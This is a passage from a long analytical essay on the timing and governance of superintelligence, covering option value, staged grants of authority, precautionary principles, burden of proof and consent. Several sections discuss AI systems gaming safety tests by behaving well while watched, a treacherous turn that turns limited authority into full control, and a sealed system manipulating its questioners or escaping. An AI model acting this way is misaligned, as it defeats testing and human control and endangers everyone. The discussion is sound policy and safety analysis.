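Empowering the system at once is a good bet in this example, but waiting is twice as good. Waiting lowers the payoff by 10 but avoids an average loss of 50. It is also better than a permanent ban, which yields 0. With these stakes, waiting is the best of the three choices whenever the chance that the system is unsafe is between 2 and 90 per cent. Below 2 per cent, the test loses more than it saves on average, and above 90 per cent, the system is so unlikely to pass that testing it isn't worthwhile. So the argument from option value counts against a permanent ban as well as an early launch.

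The example assumes that waiting leaves the choice open, but it may not. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or a war might destroy the capacity to build superintelligence. Let c be the chance that waiting closes the option for good and leaves people with 0. Waiting is then worth (1 − c) × 90 − 10, which is more than 40 if c is below about 44 per cent. But if the option closes because an engineered plague kills everyone, the result is −500 instead of 0, and waiting wins only if the chance of this is below about 7 per cent. Defenders of waiting therefore have to show that it is very unlikely to end in extinction, which is harder than showing that a pause probably won't become permanent.

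Tests may also miss things. Suppose that they catch only a fraction q of unsafe systems, with no false alarms and no risk of closure. Waiting is worth

90 − 50 × (1 − q) − 10 = 30 + 50q,

which beats 40 only if q is above 20 per cent. If the tests catch nothing, people pay 10 to learn nothing and then empower the system anyway. False alarms do the same damage as closure, because a safe system that fails a test and stays on the shelf for ever is a small permanent ban. The two weaknesses also add up. This table shows how large the chance of closure can be, for tests of different quality, before people would do better to empower at once.

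| Share of unsafe systems the tests catch | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable chance that waiting closes the option | 44% | 38% | 29% | 17% | 0% |

Finally, the example assumes that nobody can undo the decision to empower a system. If people could always notice that a system was unsafe and withdraw its authority before the system did harm, empowering now would be worth 90, more than the 80 from waiting. If they succeeded only four times in five, the two options would be worth the same. The advantage of waiting therefore depends almost entirely on the belief that a dangerous system with real authority would not give it up.

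### When precaution is hard to undo

Environmental economists soon noticed that precautions can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers pollution that accumulates, as greenhouse gases do. People who expect to learn more about the damage have a reason to emit less today, because the gas is hard to remove from the air. They also have a reason to spend less on controlling pollution today, because they cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be small. In an earlier model without unrecoverable control costs, Kolstad found that faster learning called for lower emissions at the start. With those costs included, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions at the start. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, likewise weighs the unrecoverable cost of regulating against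 the lasting benefit of avoiding damage.

Waiting for superintelligence would involve some losses that could not be recovered even if the system later proved safe. To enforce a worldwide halt, governments would have to inspect data centres, track chips and set up bodies with power over what laboratories may do. Companies might abandon half-finished data centres, and research teams might scatter. A government that expects to know much more in two years therefore has some reason to put off imposing a halt, provided it is confident that nobody will launch in those two years and that it could still impose the halt afterwards. Option value can be a reason to postpone a precaution, so someone who uses it to defend a pause has to explain why the pause can't wait.

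Waiting keeps the option open for humanity, but it also means that everyone who dies in the meantime permanently loses the chance to live to see a superintelligence. The waiting cost of 10 in the worked example has to include those deaths. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in his timing models, the figure may need to be much larger. Anyone who argues from option value therefore has to say whose options count, just as anyone comparing launch dates does.

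The economist Larry Epstein raised a more general difficulty in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). He showed that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to commit less in the meantime. Depending on how gains and losses vary with today's choice, the prospect of better information can make either a smaller or a larger first step sensible.

The chance to learn may favour a larger step, such as building a superintelligence without giving it authority. Suppose building a sealed system has a value of −5, and giving it authority afterwards would yield +100 with probability 0.3 and −100 with probability 0.7. If people would learn nothing by building it, they should not build it, because giving it authority has an expected value of −40. But if they could study the sealed system and find out which outcome would follow, they could give it authority only in the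 good case, and building it would have an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. This is roughly why Bostrom advises moving quickly to the capability and pausing just before launch. However, if the sealed system might escape, building it is already the irreversible step.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI, with models in which a technology spreads through the economy while people learn how dangerous it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that is more widely useful and improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. They give the example of language models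 in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that they harm learning.

If a disaster is coming, it tends to come early, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent at the start and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after ten years on average. After ten years without a disaster the chance has fallen to about 27 per cent, and after twenty to about 12 per cent.

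A sector should switch when the yearly gain from doing so is greater than the expected loss from being stuck:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

On the left, αQ_N is the sector's output with the new technology and Q_O is its output with the old one. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the value lost if it can't, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the damage (δ for each unit of the new technology's quality) exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

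The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually. Sectors where a disaster would do little harm switch first, and the more dangerous ones follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption is slow for a long time and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

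Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new technology starts 50 per cent more productive than the old one, that damage after a disaster would be twice the new technology's output, and that a sector has an even chance of getting stuck. The old technology improves by 1 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and the chance of a disaster is the same as in the example above. If the new technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the sector should switch after about 15 years. If it improves by 4 per cent a year, the sector should wait about 20 years, even though it would gain more from switching.

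On this argument, expecting superintelligence to bring enormous growth is a reason to be patient, though people who expect this often treat it as a reason to hurry. First, the damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector that cannot abandon a fast-improving technology faces fast-growing harm. Second, when the future is very valuable, a few years' delay loses little by comparison, which is close to Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*.

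Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their results depend on their assumptions. The most important one here is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors have switched. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He finds that if regulators learn about harms only by watching people use AI, the case for faster adoption is generally stronger, because people can discover problems and react to them sooner.

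Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A school system that adopts a bad tutoring program survives to act on what it learns. Nobody can learn from a system that kills everyone, so Gans's argument applies to superintelligence only if smaller failures that people survive would give warning first. If they would, using less powerful systems widely is a good way to learn. If the dangerous behaviour appears only once a system has enough power to succeed, years of harmless use teach people very little, and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would be wrong to be reassured by them.

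Regulators may also know less than the companies they regulate. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will discover about a technology's harms and benefits. A fixed tax on research up to a hard quota protects the regulator best against the worst case. Other schemes can do very badly, especially when the technology has rare but extreme dangers. If the regulator learns too, she should raise the quota when she thinks that learning more is worth the risk of more research, and lower it when she becomes more worried, perhaps forcing the developer to stop early. According to a paper by the economist Li Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo have since shown that an adjustable speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee.

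Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The regulator in his model wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe at about 1 per cent, but can delay development by only a year before a rival catches up. Gan bases his numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in its example of 18 months of full-speed development. On those figures, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times.

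If a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes about three months. The laboratory therefore needs at least 17 months for safety alone, out of the 30 it has (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the forecasters' figures imply, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any plan.

Gan's preferred plan is to do the safety research first and then repeat the development that would have happened anyway. He assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for such a plan to keep both promises, one version of the plan has an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full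 speed. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over five years.

His figures are no firmer than the judgements he starts from, and his model leaves out the rival's own behaviour. But the 57 per cent minimum, like the 20 per cent minimum in the worked example, means that people gain from waiting only if they learn fast enough. Nobody has yet measured how fast safety research reduces the danger.

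### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's timing paper includes a model in which people learn by testing. His simpler models use one number for the progress of safety work, but he points out that this work both makes a system less dangerous and shows people how dangerous it is. When he separates these two effects, the best plan is a policy that specifies, for each moment and each set of test results, whether to launch or keep working, rather than a launch date calculated in advance.

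The model starts when a system that could be launched already exists. Nobody knows the chance that launching it would kill everyone, so people begin by treating 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent as equally likely, which makes the average 50 per cent. Safety work then lowers the true risk, quickly for the first few months and more slowly afterwards. Each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth, people run a test. A system whose risk is 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

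At the rate of progress Bostrom assumes, the first test comes after about two months, when safety work alone has cut the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to about 24 per cent, because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. If it fails, they should raise it to about 64 per cent. The second test comes after about seven months, when safety work alone would have cut the average risk to 32 per cent. People whose system has passed both tests would put the risk at about 13 per cent and can reasonably launch soon, while those whose system has failed both should keep working.

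Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period. Each step compares launching with waiting a little longer, given what people might learn from later tests. In most of his scenarios the average delay is short but not zero, and it is usually best to launch within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. Testing sometimes leads to an earlier launch than the best fixed pause and sometimes to a safer one, and in either case people do better on average. The percentage gains are small, which Bostrom attributes largely to his assumption that the tests are few and rather insensitive.

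The tests are weak. They can tell a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. A system whose risk started at 95 per cent has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing both of the first two tests, and if it did, its true risk would still be about 61 per cent. Bostrom also treats each result as an independent draw. If every test had the same blind spot, passing a second one would be much less reassuring than he calculates.

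A more serious gap in the model, where superintelligence is concerned, is that a system's chance of failing a test depends only on how dangerous it is, not on whether it wants to pass. A system that knew people were testing it, and that wanted authority, would have a motive to behave well until the tests were over. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, good results would be a reason for confidence in mediocre systems but not in very capable ones. In the worked example, q might be high for weak systems and below 20 per cent for very capable ones.

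Bostrom also acknowledges that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A laboratory that has spent billions and told its investors when to expect the product might run every test and launch on schedule whatever it found. It would then have waited to keep its options open without ever using them. Officials might instead reject a system however many tests it passed, because they would be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for cures. The policy would amount to a fixed launch date in the first case and a ban in the second.

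### Granting authority in stages

So far the choice has been between giving a system full authority and giving it none, with some testing in between. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, only a long series of improvements and deployments, and he expects the comparison to carry over to that case. If deployment is gradual, people have more choices than the decision tables allow. They can let a system answer questions before it carries out instructions, and carry out instructions long before it has a standing mandate. They can also limit where it works. For governments that cannot set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the new technology where it could do most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough, and allowing it elsewhere.

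Giving a superintelligence power in stages weakens the symmetry objection, which gets much of its force from treating waiting and empowering as opposites. For example, if a superintelligence designs new drugs while people run the laboratories and clinical trials, people get part of the benefit that critics say precaution would forfeit and take only part of the risk. They may also learn things that tests in isolation would not show.

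The worked example can be extended to cover this. Suppose that people first give the system a tenth of its eventual authority, and that this reveals whether it is safe. They lose 9 by delaying the rest. If the system is unsafe, it does a tenth of the damage (−50) and people then withdraw its authority. The trial is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 9 = 76,

which is a little less than a perfect test in a sealed laboratory (80) and much better than empowering at once (40). If sealed tests would catch only half of unsafe systems, they are worth 55 and the trial is clearly the best choice.

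But this calculation assumes that people can end the trial. Let s be the chance that an unsafe system uses its small share of authority to take the rest, raising the damage from 50 to 500. The trial is then worth 76 − 45s, which is less than the half-reliable laboratory tests once s passes about 47 per cent, and less than empowering at once when s passes 80 per cent. The result is the same if an unsafe system behaves well while it is weak, because people then learn nothing from the trial and empower it anyway. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. So a staged grant is most useful with systems that make honest mistakes and least useful with a system that is deliberately waiting for more power.

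A system can also become hard to remove without any plan of its own. A hospital that has let its pharmacists go can't do without the system that replaced them, even if nothing prevents anyone from switching it off. Acemoglu and Lensman include a probability η that a sector can't switch back, but they assume that sectors get stuck independently of one another. If one superintelligence, or a few copies of it, did the work in many sectors, a single failure could trap all of them at once, because the old technology would no longer be running anywhere and the people who knew how to run it would have found other jobs.

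The scope problem that Thoma described also arises here, since each extension of authority would look small by itself. After each successful stage, refusing to go further would be harder to justify to the people who had benefited. Going slowly also adds danger. As Gan points out, part of the danger builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, so spreading the same progress over more months increases that part and leaves the danger of each new step unchanged.

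Some of these problems have partial remedies. Governments could make every grant of authority expire on a set date, so that it would continue only if officials decided to renew it. They could also require hospitals and power companies to keep enough trained staff to run without the system, and to practise doing so. That would be expensive, and would look most wasteful while the system was working well. Without such staff, an expiry date would protect nobody, because officials would have to renew the grant every time to keep the hospitals open.

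## The case that those who would empower it must meet a higher standard

If a grant of authority lapses unless officials renew it, the people who want it to continue have to make their case. A third argument for waiting applies the same idea to the whole choice about superintelligence. It concerns justification, whereas the arguments from extinction and option value concern outcomes. Someone who accepts it can agree that waiting and empowering might both end in catastrophe, and even admit to not knowing which is more dangerous, but still hold that the people who want to empower a superintelligence have more to prove.

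In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a murderer are both terrible mistakes, but only the prosecution has to prove its case. Anyone who applies this analogy to superintelligence has to explain why its developers are like the prosecution and the people who want to stop them are not.

### A precaution that passes its own test

A principle that forbids a pause as firmly as a launch cannot put the burden of proof on either side. Steel revises the precautionary principle so that it does not condemn the measures it recommends, and he first explains why some simpler revisions fail. One sets a fixed threshold of evidence to exclude far-fetched dangers. But the side effects of a precaution may also meet the threshold, and the principle then recommends both for and against the precaution. Another revision considers only the danger that prompted the precaution. On this view,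 a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is being cautious about infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a serious and plausible harm in this way. He also thinks that Gardiner's conditions avoid contradiction only by limiting maximin to easy cases.

Steel keeps the three elements that Manson identified (harm, knowledge and remedy) but lets people adjust them to the case. He calls each way of filling them in a *version* of the principle. One version bans any activity that might possibly cause irreversible harm. Another requires people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence that it will cause such harm. Three constraints limit which versions people may use:

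- Uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction against serious threats, so people should avoid rules that let scientific doubt postpone precautions for ever.
- *Consistency*: the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

Steel calls the last two together *proportionality*. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances, nobody can use the principle to justify one.

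### A ban, a moratorium and limits on authority

For superintelligence, the harm in the test is human extinction, and the rule is that people should not take any course of action that threatens to cause it. The lowest standard of evidence for such a threat is bare possibility, which rules out every option, as Manson's parity argument showed. A higher standard, in a version that Boyer-Kassem discusses, requires "a scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from the activity to the catastrophe. A still higher one requires good evidence that each step of the mechanism would occur.

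A permanent ban probably fails at the middle standard. Someone could engineer a plague that only a superintelligence could have stopped, and because the ban never ends, this has to happen only once, ever. At the higher standard this scenario looks weaker, since nobody has good evidence about what an unbuilt machine could prevent. But the danger of empowering a superintelligence also depends on what an unbuilt machine would do, so the higher standard may remove the reason for the ban as well. The ban is even harder to justify if permanent stagnation counts as a harm, because the ban itself might then be the catastrophe.

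A *conditional moratorium* lasts until somebody shows that the system is acceptably safe. The same plague might strike during the wait, and at the middle standard this counts against the moratorium. Raising the standard helps the moratorium more than it helps the ban, because an objector must show that the system would have been safe in order to show that an earlier launch would have saved humanity, and the moratorium ends once anyone shows that the system is safe. But a system with an 80 per cent chance of being safe may be likely to save humanity and still have a one-in-five chance of destroying it. An objector could call that good evidence that the system would have saved humanity, though the advocate of the moratorium can answer that it is also good evidence of danger.

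Enforcing a moratorium poses a separate problem. A government that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war by a mechanism that everyone understands, and the argument about safety does not remove this danger. A moratorium that relies on inspections and trade sanctions is much more likely to pass the test than one that relies on air strikes. Steel's example of Iraq suggests that he would judge a moratorium enforced by air strikes harshly.

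*Limits on authority* would let people build a superintelligence but restrict what it may do. The same version of the principle has to judge the limited system too. A sealed oracle could manipulate the people who question it, which is a plausible mechanism, so at the middle standard the limits are not enough. They would be enough for a weaker system with no realistic way to escape. For a superintelligence, they are enough only at a standard that the danger of full authority meets but the danger of escape does not.

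Steel doesn't express the knowledge condition as a probability here, but we can use numbers to show how the verdicts change as the standard rises. In the earlier example with the 29-year wait, a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a moratorium of that length lowers the total chance of extinction to about 4 per cent. Suppose using a superintelligence with limited authority during those years adds a 5 per cent chance that it breaks out and kills everyone, which raises the total to about 9 per cent. Under a permanent ban, the other dangers in the example (0.1 per cent a year) add up to a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a thousand years. The table rules out any course of action whose chance of extinction reaches the threshold.

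| Course of action | Chance of extinction | Threshold 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 20% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Limits on authority, then launch | 9% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Moratorium, then launch | 4% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permanent ban | 63% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

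At a threshold of 1 per cent, the rule forbids every option. At 5 per cent, only the moratorium passes. At 10 per cent, the limits on authority also pass, and they are preferable on efficiency grounds because people would get some of the benefits sooner. At 25 per cent, the rule permits launching at once, so it justifies no precaution. The ban fails at all four thresholds, although its chance of causing extinction over a single century is just under 10 per cent, so someone who looked no further ahead could defend it at that threshold.

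These results favour a moratorium only because of the numbers in the example. If a launch today carried a 3 per cent risk and the moratorium 4 per cent, any threshold that forbade launching would forbid the moratorium too. The consistency test therefore gives guidance only when the threshold falls between the two risks, and people need some idea of which risk is greater to place it there. The test also does not stop anyone from choosing a threshold of 5 per cent because they want a moratorium, or 10 per cent because they want limits.

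### Who has to prove what

Even a consistent principle does not settle who must produce the evidence. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) argues that the burden should fall on whoever wants to take the risk, as it does under the Wingspread statement. But his version of the strong principle covers only serious threats, and the proponent can overcome its presumption against the activity.

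Sachs, an American law professor, wrote about the regulation of chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act as it then stood, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and manufacturers did not have to assess their products routinely. As a result, nobody had basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. By contrast, a company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine. Sachs thinks that companies will investigate dangers properly only if they must do so before they can sell. He also thinks that people who endanger others for profit morally owe them a justification.

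He rejects two of the critics' main charges. The principle does not demand zero risk, since regulators applying the drug rules approve medicines that have side effects. Nor does it ignore trade-offs. A legislature could require the developer, instead of the government, to weigh an activity's benefits against its costs and prove that the benefits are greater. A company that wanted to launch a superintelligence could then cite the 170,000 people who die every day. It could even submit Bostrom's calculations, but it would have to supply good evidence for the two numbers he leaves open, the present risk and the speed at which research reduces it.

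The burden of proof matters only while the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the public will tolerate a launch risk of up to 10 per cent, and the evidence puts the risk somewhere between 2 and 40 per cent. If a regulator has to prove that the risk is too high, the launch goes ahead. If the developer has to prove that it is low enough, the launch is delayed. Once research narrows the range to between 2 and 5 per cent, or between 20 and 40, the decision is the same whoever has the burden. Sachs concedes that strong precaution does not suit every risk, but he thinks it suits cases of pervasive uncertainty about how bad or how likely a harm is, and cases where fairness is at issue. Superintelligence seems to fit both descriptions.

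Drug approval works because a company can first try a medicine on a few volunteers, and there is no comparable trial for a system that could kill everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that laboratories' present safety tests cannot show that such a system is safe either. No finite set of tests covers every situation that a system will encounter, and a clever system may hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the system before they know whether doing so is safe. If it might be persuasive enough to manipulate them, someone would have to rule that out before running the tests meant to rule it out.

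If nobody can devise a better kind of evidence, shifting the burden of proof amounts to a permanent ban, which does poorly on Steel's test. A legislature could avoid this by specifying in advance what would count as enough proof and reviewing those requirements as methods improve. Developers would then at least know what to work on.

It is also unclear who counts as the proponent. Someone who wants governments to inspect every large data centre worldwide is proposing an activity too, and a dangerous one if it leads to conflict. Some defenders of precaution answer that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. But Steel points out that passing a regulation is an action, so a government's duty not to cause harm applies to the regulation as well. Those who want developers to bear the burden therefore need a better reason than the difference between acting and refraining.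 Sachs's argument about information supplies part of that reason, since developers are usually best placed to investigate their own systems.

### Risks that nobody agreed to bear

Häggström offers a different reason, using an analogy. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anybody would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the AI model GPT-5. With AI, the possible gains and losses are far greater and nobody knows the probability of disaster, but the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

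The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still described further work as "highly desirable". Before the test, no one consulted the people whose lives depended on the calculation.

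According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar's *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur base the whole precautionary principle on consent. On their view, you may play Russian roulette with your own life if you think it worth the risk, but it is wrong to point the revolver at someone who hasn't agreed, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions. They take precaution to concern who has to bear a risk, so no amount of benefit can override it.

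Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on all of humanity. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. If the comparison holds, a laboratory that believes superintelligence is worth the risk still needs humanity's permission to build it.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept the moral rule but doubt that it can govern public decisions. Cars kill innocent people every day through crashes and pollution, and future generations and campaigners against cars have not accepted the risk, even if road users arguably have. Governments allow traffic anyway because making it completely safe would cost too much. The two philosophers therefore treat precaution as a political principle, under which a community should use public debate to reconcile its duty not to endanger people without their consent with its other goals. For example,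 a country suffering from famine may reasonably accept riskier crops than a rich one.

Häggström also stops short of the absolute rule. If each person had a veto, he says, no large project could go ahead and technological progress would stop. He cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it gives people no way to opt out. So he asks instead for collective, democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition holds at present. In his criticism of Bostrom's timing paper, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

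People would also have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable chance of extinction a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2 per cent. Häggström does not disclose his, but he thinks the present danger is well into double digits, and he warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If every new model carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Voters would therefore have to agree to a limit on the total risk, since consent to a single release would settle very little.

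### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for both safety and consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions that must hold before anyone lifts it:

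1. Scientists must have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The public must also support it, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in".

Almost 65,000 people had signed the petition by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. By late July 2026 the count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy run by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

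The list is broad, but the signatories are only about one person in 110,000. A poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement is better evidence of public opinion. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because some of those 95 per cent may have wanted only light rules or had no opinion.

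In Steel's terms the statement proposes a conditional moratorium, but Hardin quotes Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety. Whether Russell is right depends on how people read the first condition. A few qualified sceptics could prevent a *broad* consensus for decades. The condition also says "will be done safely", so proof that a safe method exists would not be enough. Scientists would also have to agree that developers will use it. On a strict reading, the prohibition might never end.

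The first condition also ignores the risks of waiting. Suppose scientists came to agree that a launch carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction and that an engineered plague was 10 per cent likely to kill everyone before then. The prohibition would stay in force because a 1 per cent risk is hardly safe, even though the version of the principle that justified it would by then imply that waiting was wrong. An amendment could fix this by lowering the safety requirement as the danger of delay rises.

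The prohibition applies to *development*, so it would stop laboratories from building a sealed system to study. That makes sense if such a system might escape. But scientists would then have to reach their consensus through theory and experiments on weaker systems, which may take much longer.

Efficiency also requires people to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) contrasts the statement with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 declaration that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by 6 October. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to create technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Creating these tools would be much less burdensome than a prohibition, but they would protect people only if someone used them. The Pro-Human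 AI Declaration of March 2026 combines the two approaches. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), it repeats the demand for scientific consensus and public support, and also calls for off-switches and a prohibition on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

### Those who have not agreed to wait

The argument from consent can also be made against delay. A woman of 80 with heart failure has not agreed to a thirty-year moratorium, which would almost certainly deprive her of any cure that a superintelligence might find. If it is wrong to risk her life on a launch without her consent, it may seem equally wrong to let her die by delaying the launch without it.

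The reply that her heart disease kills her, and not a moratorium, is weaker than it looks. A man who blocks an ambulance can't excuse himself by blaming the illness, and governments enforcing a moratorium would likewise be forcibly stopping other people from producing what might save her.

A better reply is that she can consent to risks to her own life but not to her neighbours' lives. She may take an experimental drug that will probably kill her, but she may not demand one whose manufacture has a one-in-five chance of blowing up the town, even if she would gladly accept that risk herself. A launch therefore wrongs the people who refuse it in a way that delay does not wrong her, because they have a claim not to be killed and she has no claim to a cure that might kill them.

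This reply supports the moratorium only to the extent that superintelligence would endanger other people. It gives governments no reason to deny her medicines that scientists discover with weaker AI systems, and it does not make her loss small. If a moratorium is justified, those who impose it owe a good deal to the people who will die during it, including generous funding for ordinary research on ageing and disease and a serious effort to end the delay as soon as it is safe.

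Her claim also becomes stronger if waiting is dangerous for everyone. If nuclear war is a real possibility during the moratorium, governments are also risking the lives of people who didn't agree to wait, so both sides can make the same complaint. The argument from consent then depends on the same comparison of dangers as the other arguments.

### Is it only a preference for the present?

Critics of precaution suspect that its appeal comes from attachment to the status quo. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar describe the complaint of *proactionary* thinkers, who want societies to promote innovation and deal with its problems as they appear. These thinkers ask whether our situation is so hard to improve that we should never take a risk to improve it.

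In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for detecting this bias. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, has to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they favour it merely because it is the present amount. Bostrom and Ord were mainly concerned with human intelligence. People who oppose drugs that would make everyone cleverer seldom want everyone to be a little less clever.

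For superintelligence, the quantity might be the ability of the most powerful AI system. A critic could ask an advocate of a pause whether she would like to go back to the AI of 2015. If she would, she passes the test. If not, she can accept that today's level isn't ideal and that a higher one would be better if humanity reached it safely, but object to the danger of getting there. Bostrom and Ord allow this kind of answer, since they accept that the costs and risks of a change can be good reasons against it. The test is harder to pass for someone who wants a permanent ban whatever the evidence of safety.

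A variant of the test separates the two kinds of objector. Suppose that a safe superintelligence has been running for a century, that people live to 300 with its help, and that it is about to wear out. Anyone who would let it go without trying to replace it, and go back to dying at 80, must think the world is better without such machines. Most people would probably want a replacement. But if the only replacement were a new design with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, many of them would want to test it for longer, as advocates of a pause do now. Since they already live with superintelligence, their caution cannot come from attachment to a world without it.

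Defenders of the higher standard shouldn't appeal to the status quo. Companies are building more capable systems every year, so a worldwide halt would be an enormous change. If the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted change, it would fall on the people who want to stop. The higher standard can be defended without that appeal. Suppose that a machine with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone were due to switch itself on tomorrow. Few people would think that an engineer needed the world's permission to unplug it. It seems to matter that one choice exposes people to death and the other withholds a benefit, whichever of them counts as the change. That difference would disappear if the engineer could stop the machine only by starting a nuclear war, because both choices would then expose people to death.

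### What a majority could and could not authorise

If most of the world's adults voted, after a long and honest debate, to launch a superintelligence at an estimated risk of 5 per cent, the companies would no longer be acting on their own authority, which would answer Häggström's complaint against them. The vote would also settle questions that experts can't answer, such as how much danger people will accept for a much longer life and how to weigh the claims of the old against those of the young. Communities often settle smaller conflicts of this kind by voting.

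The vote would not make the launch safer. If the true risk were 50 per cent, the voters would have agreed to something other than what they got, so their consent is only as good as the evidence behind it. Someone still has to meet the burden of proof that Sachs describes before a vote means anything. The majority also could not consent for the people who voted no, just as one passenger in the taxi can't agree to the jump on behalf of the other two. Small children and the people who would otherwise be born later can't vote at all.

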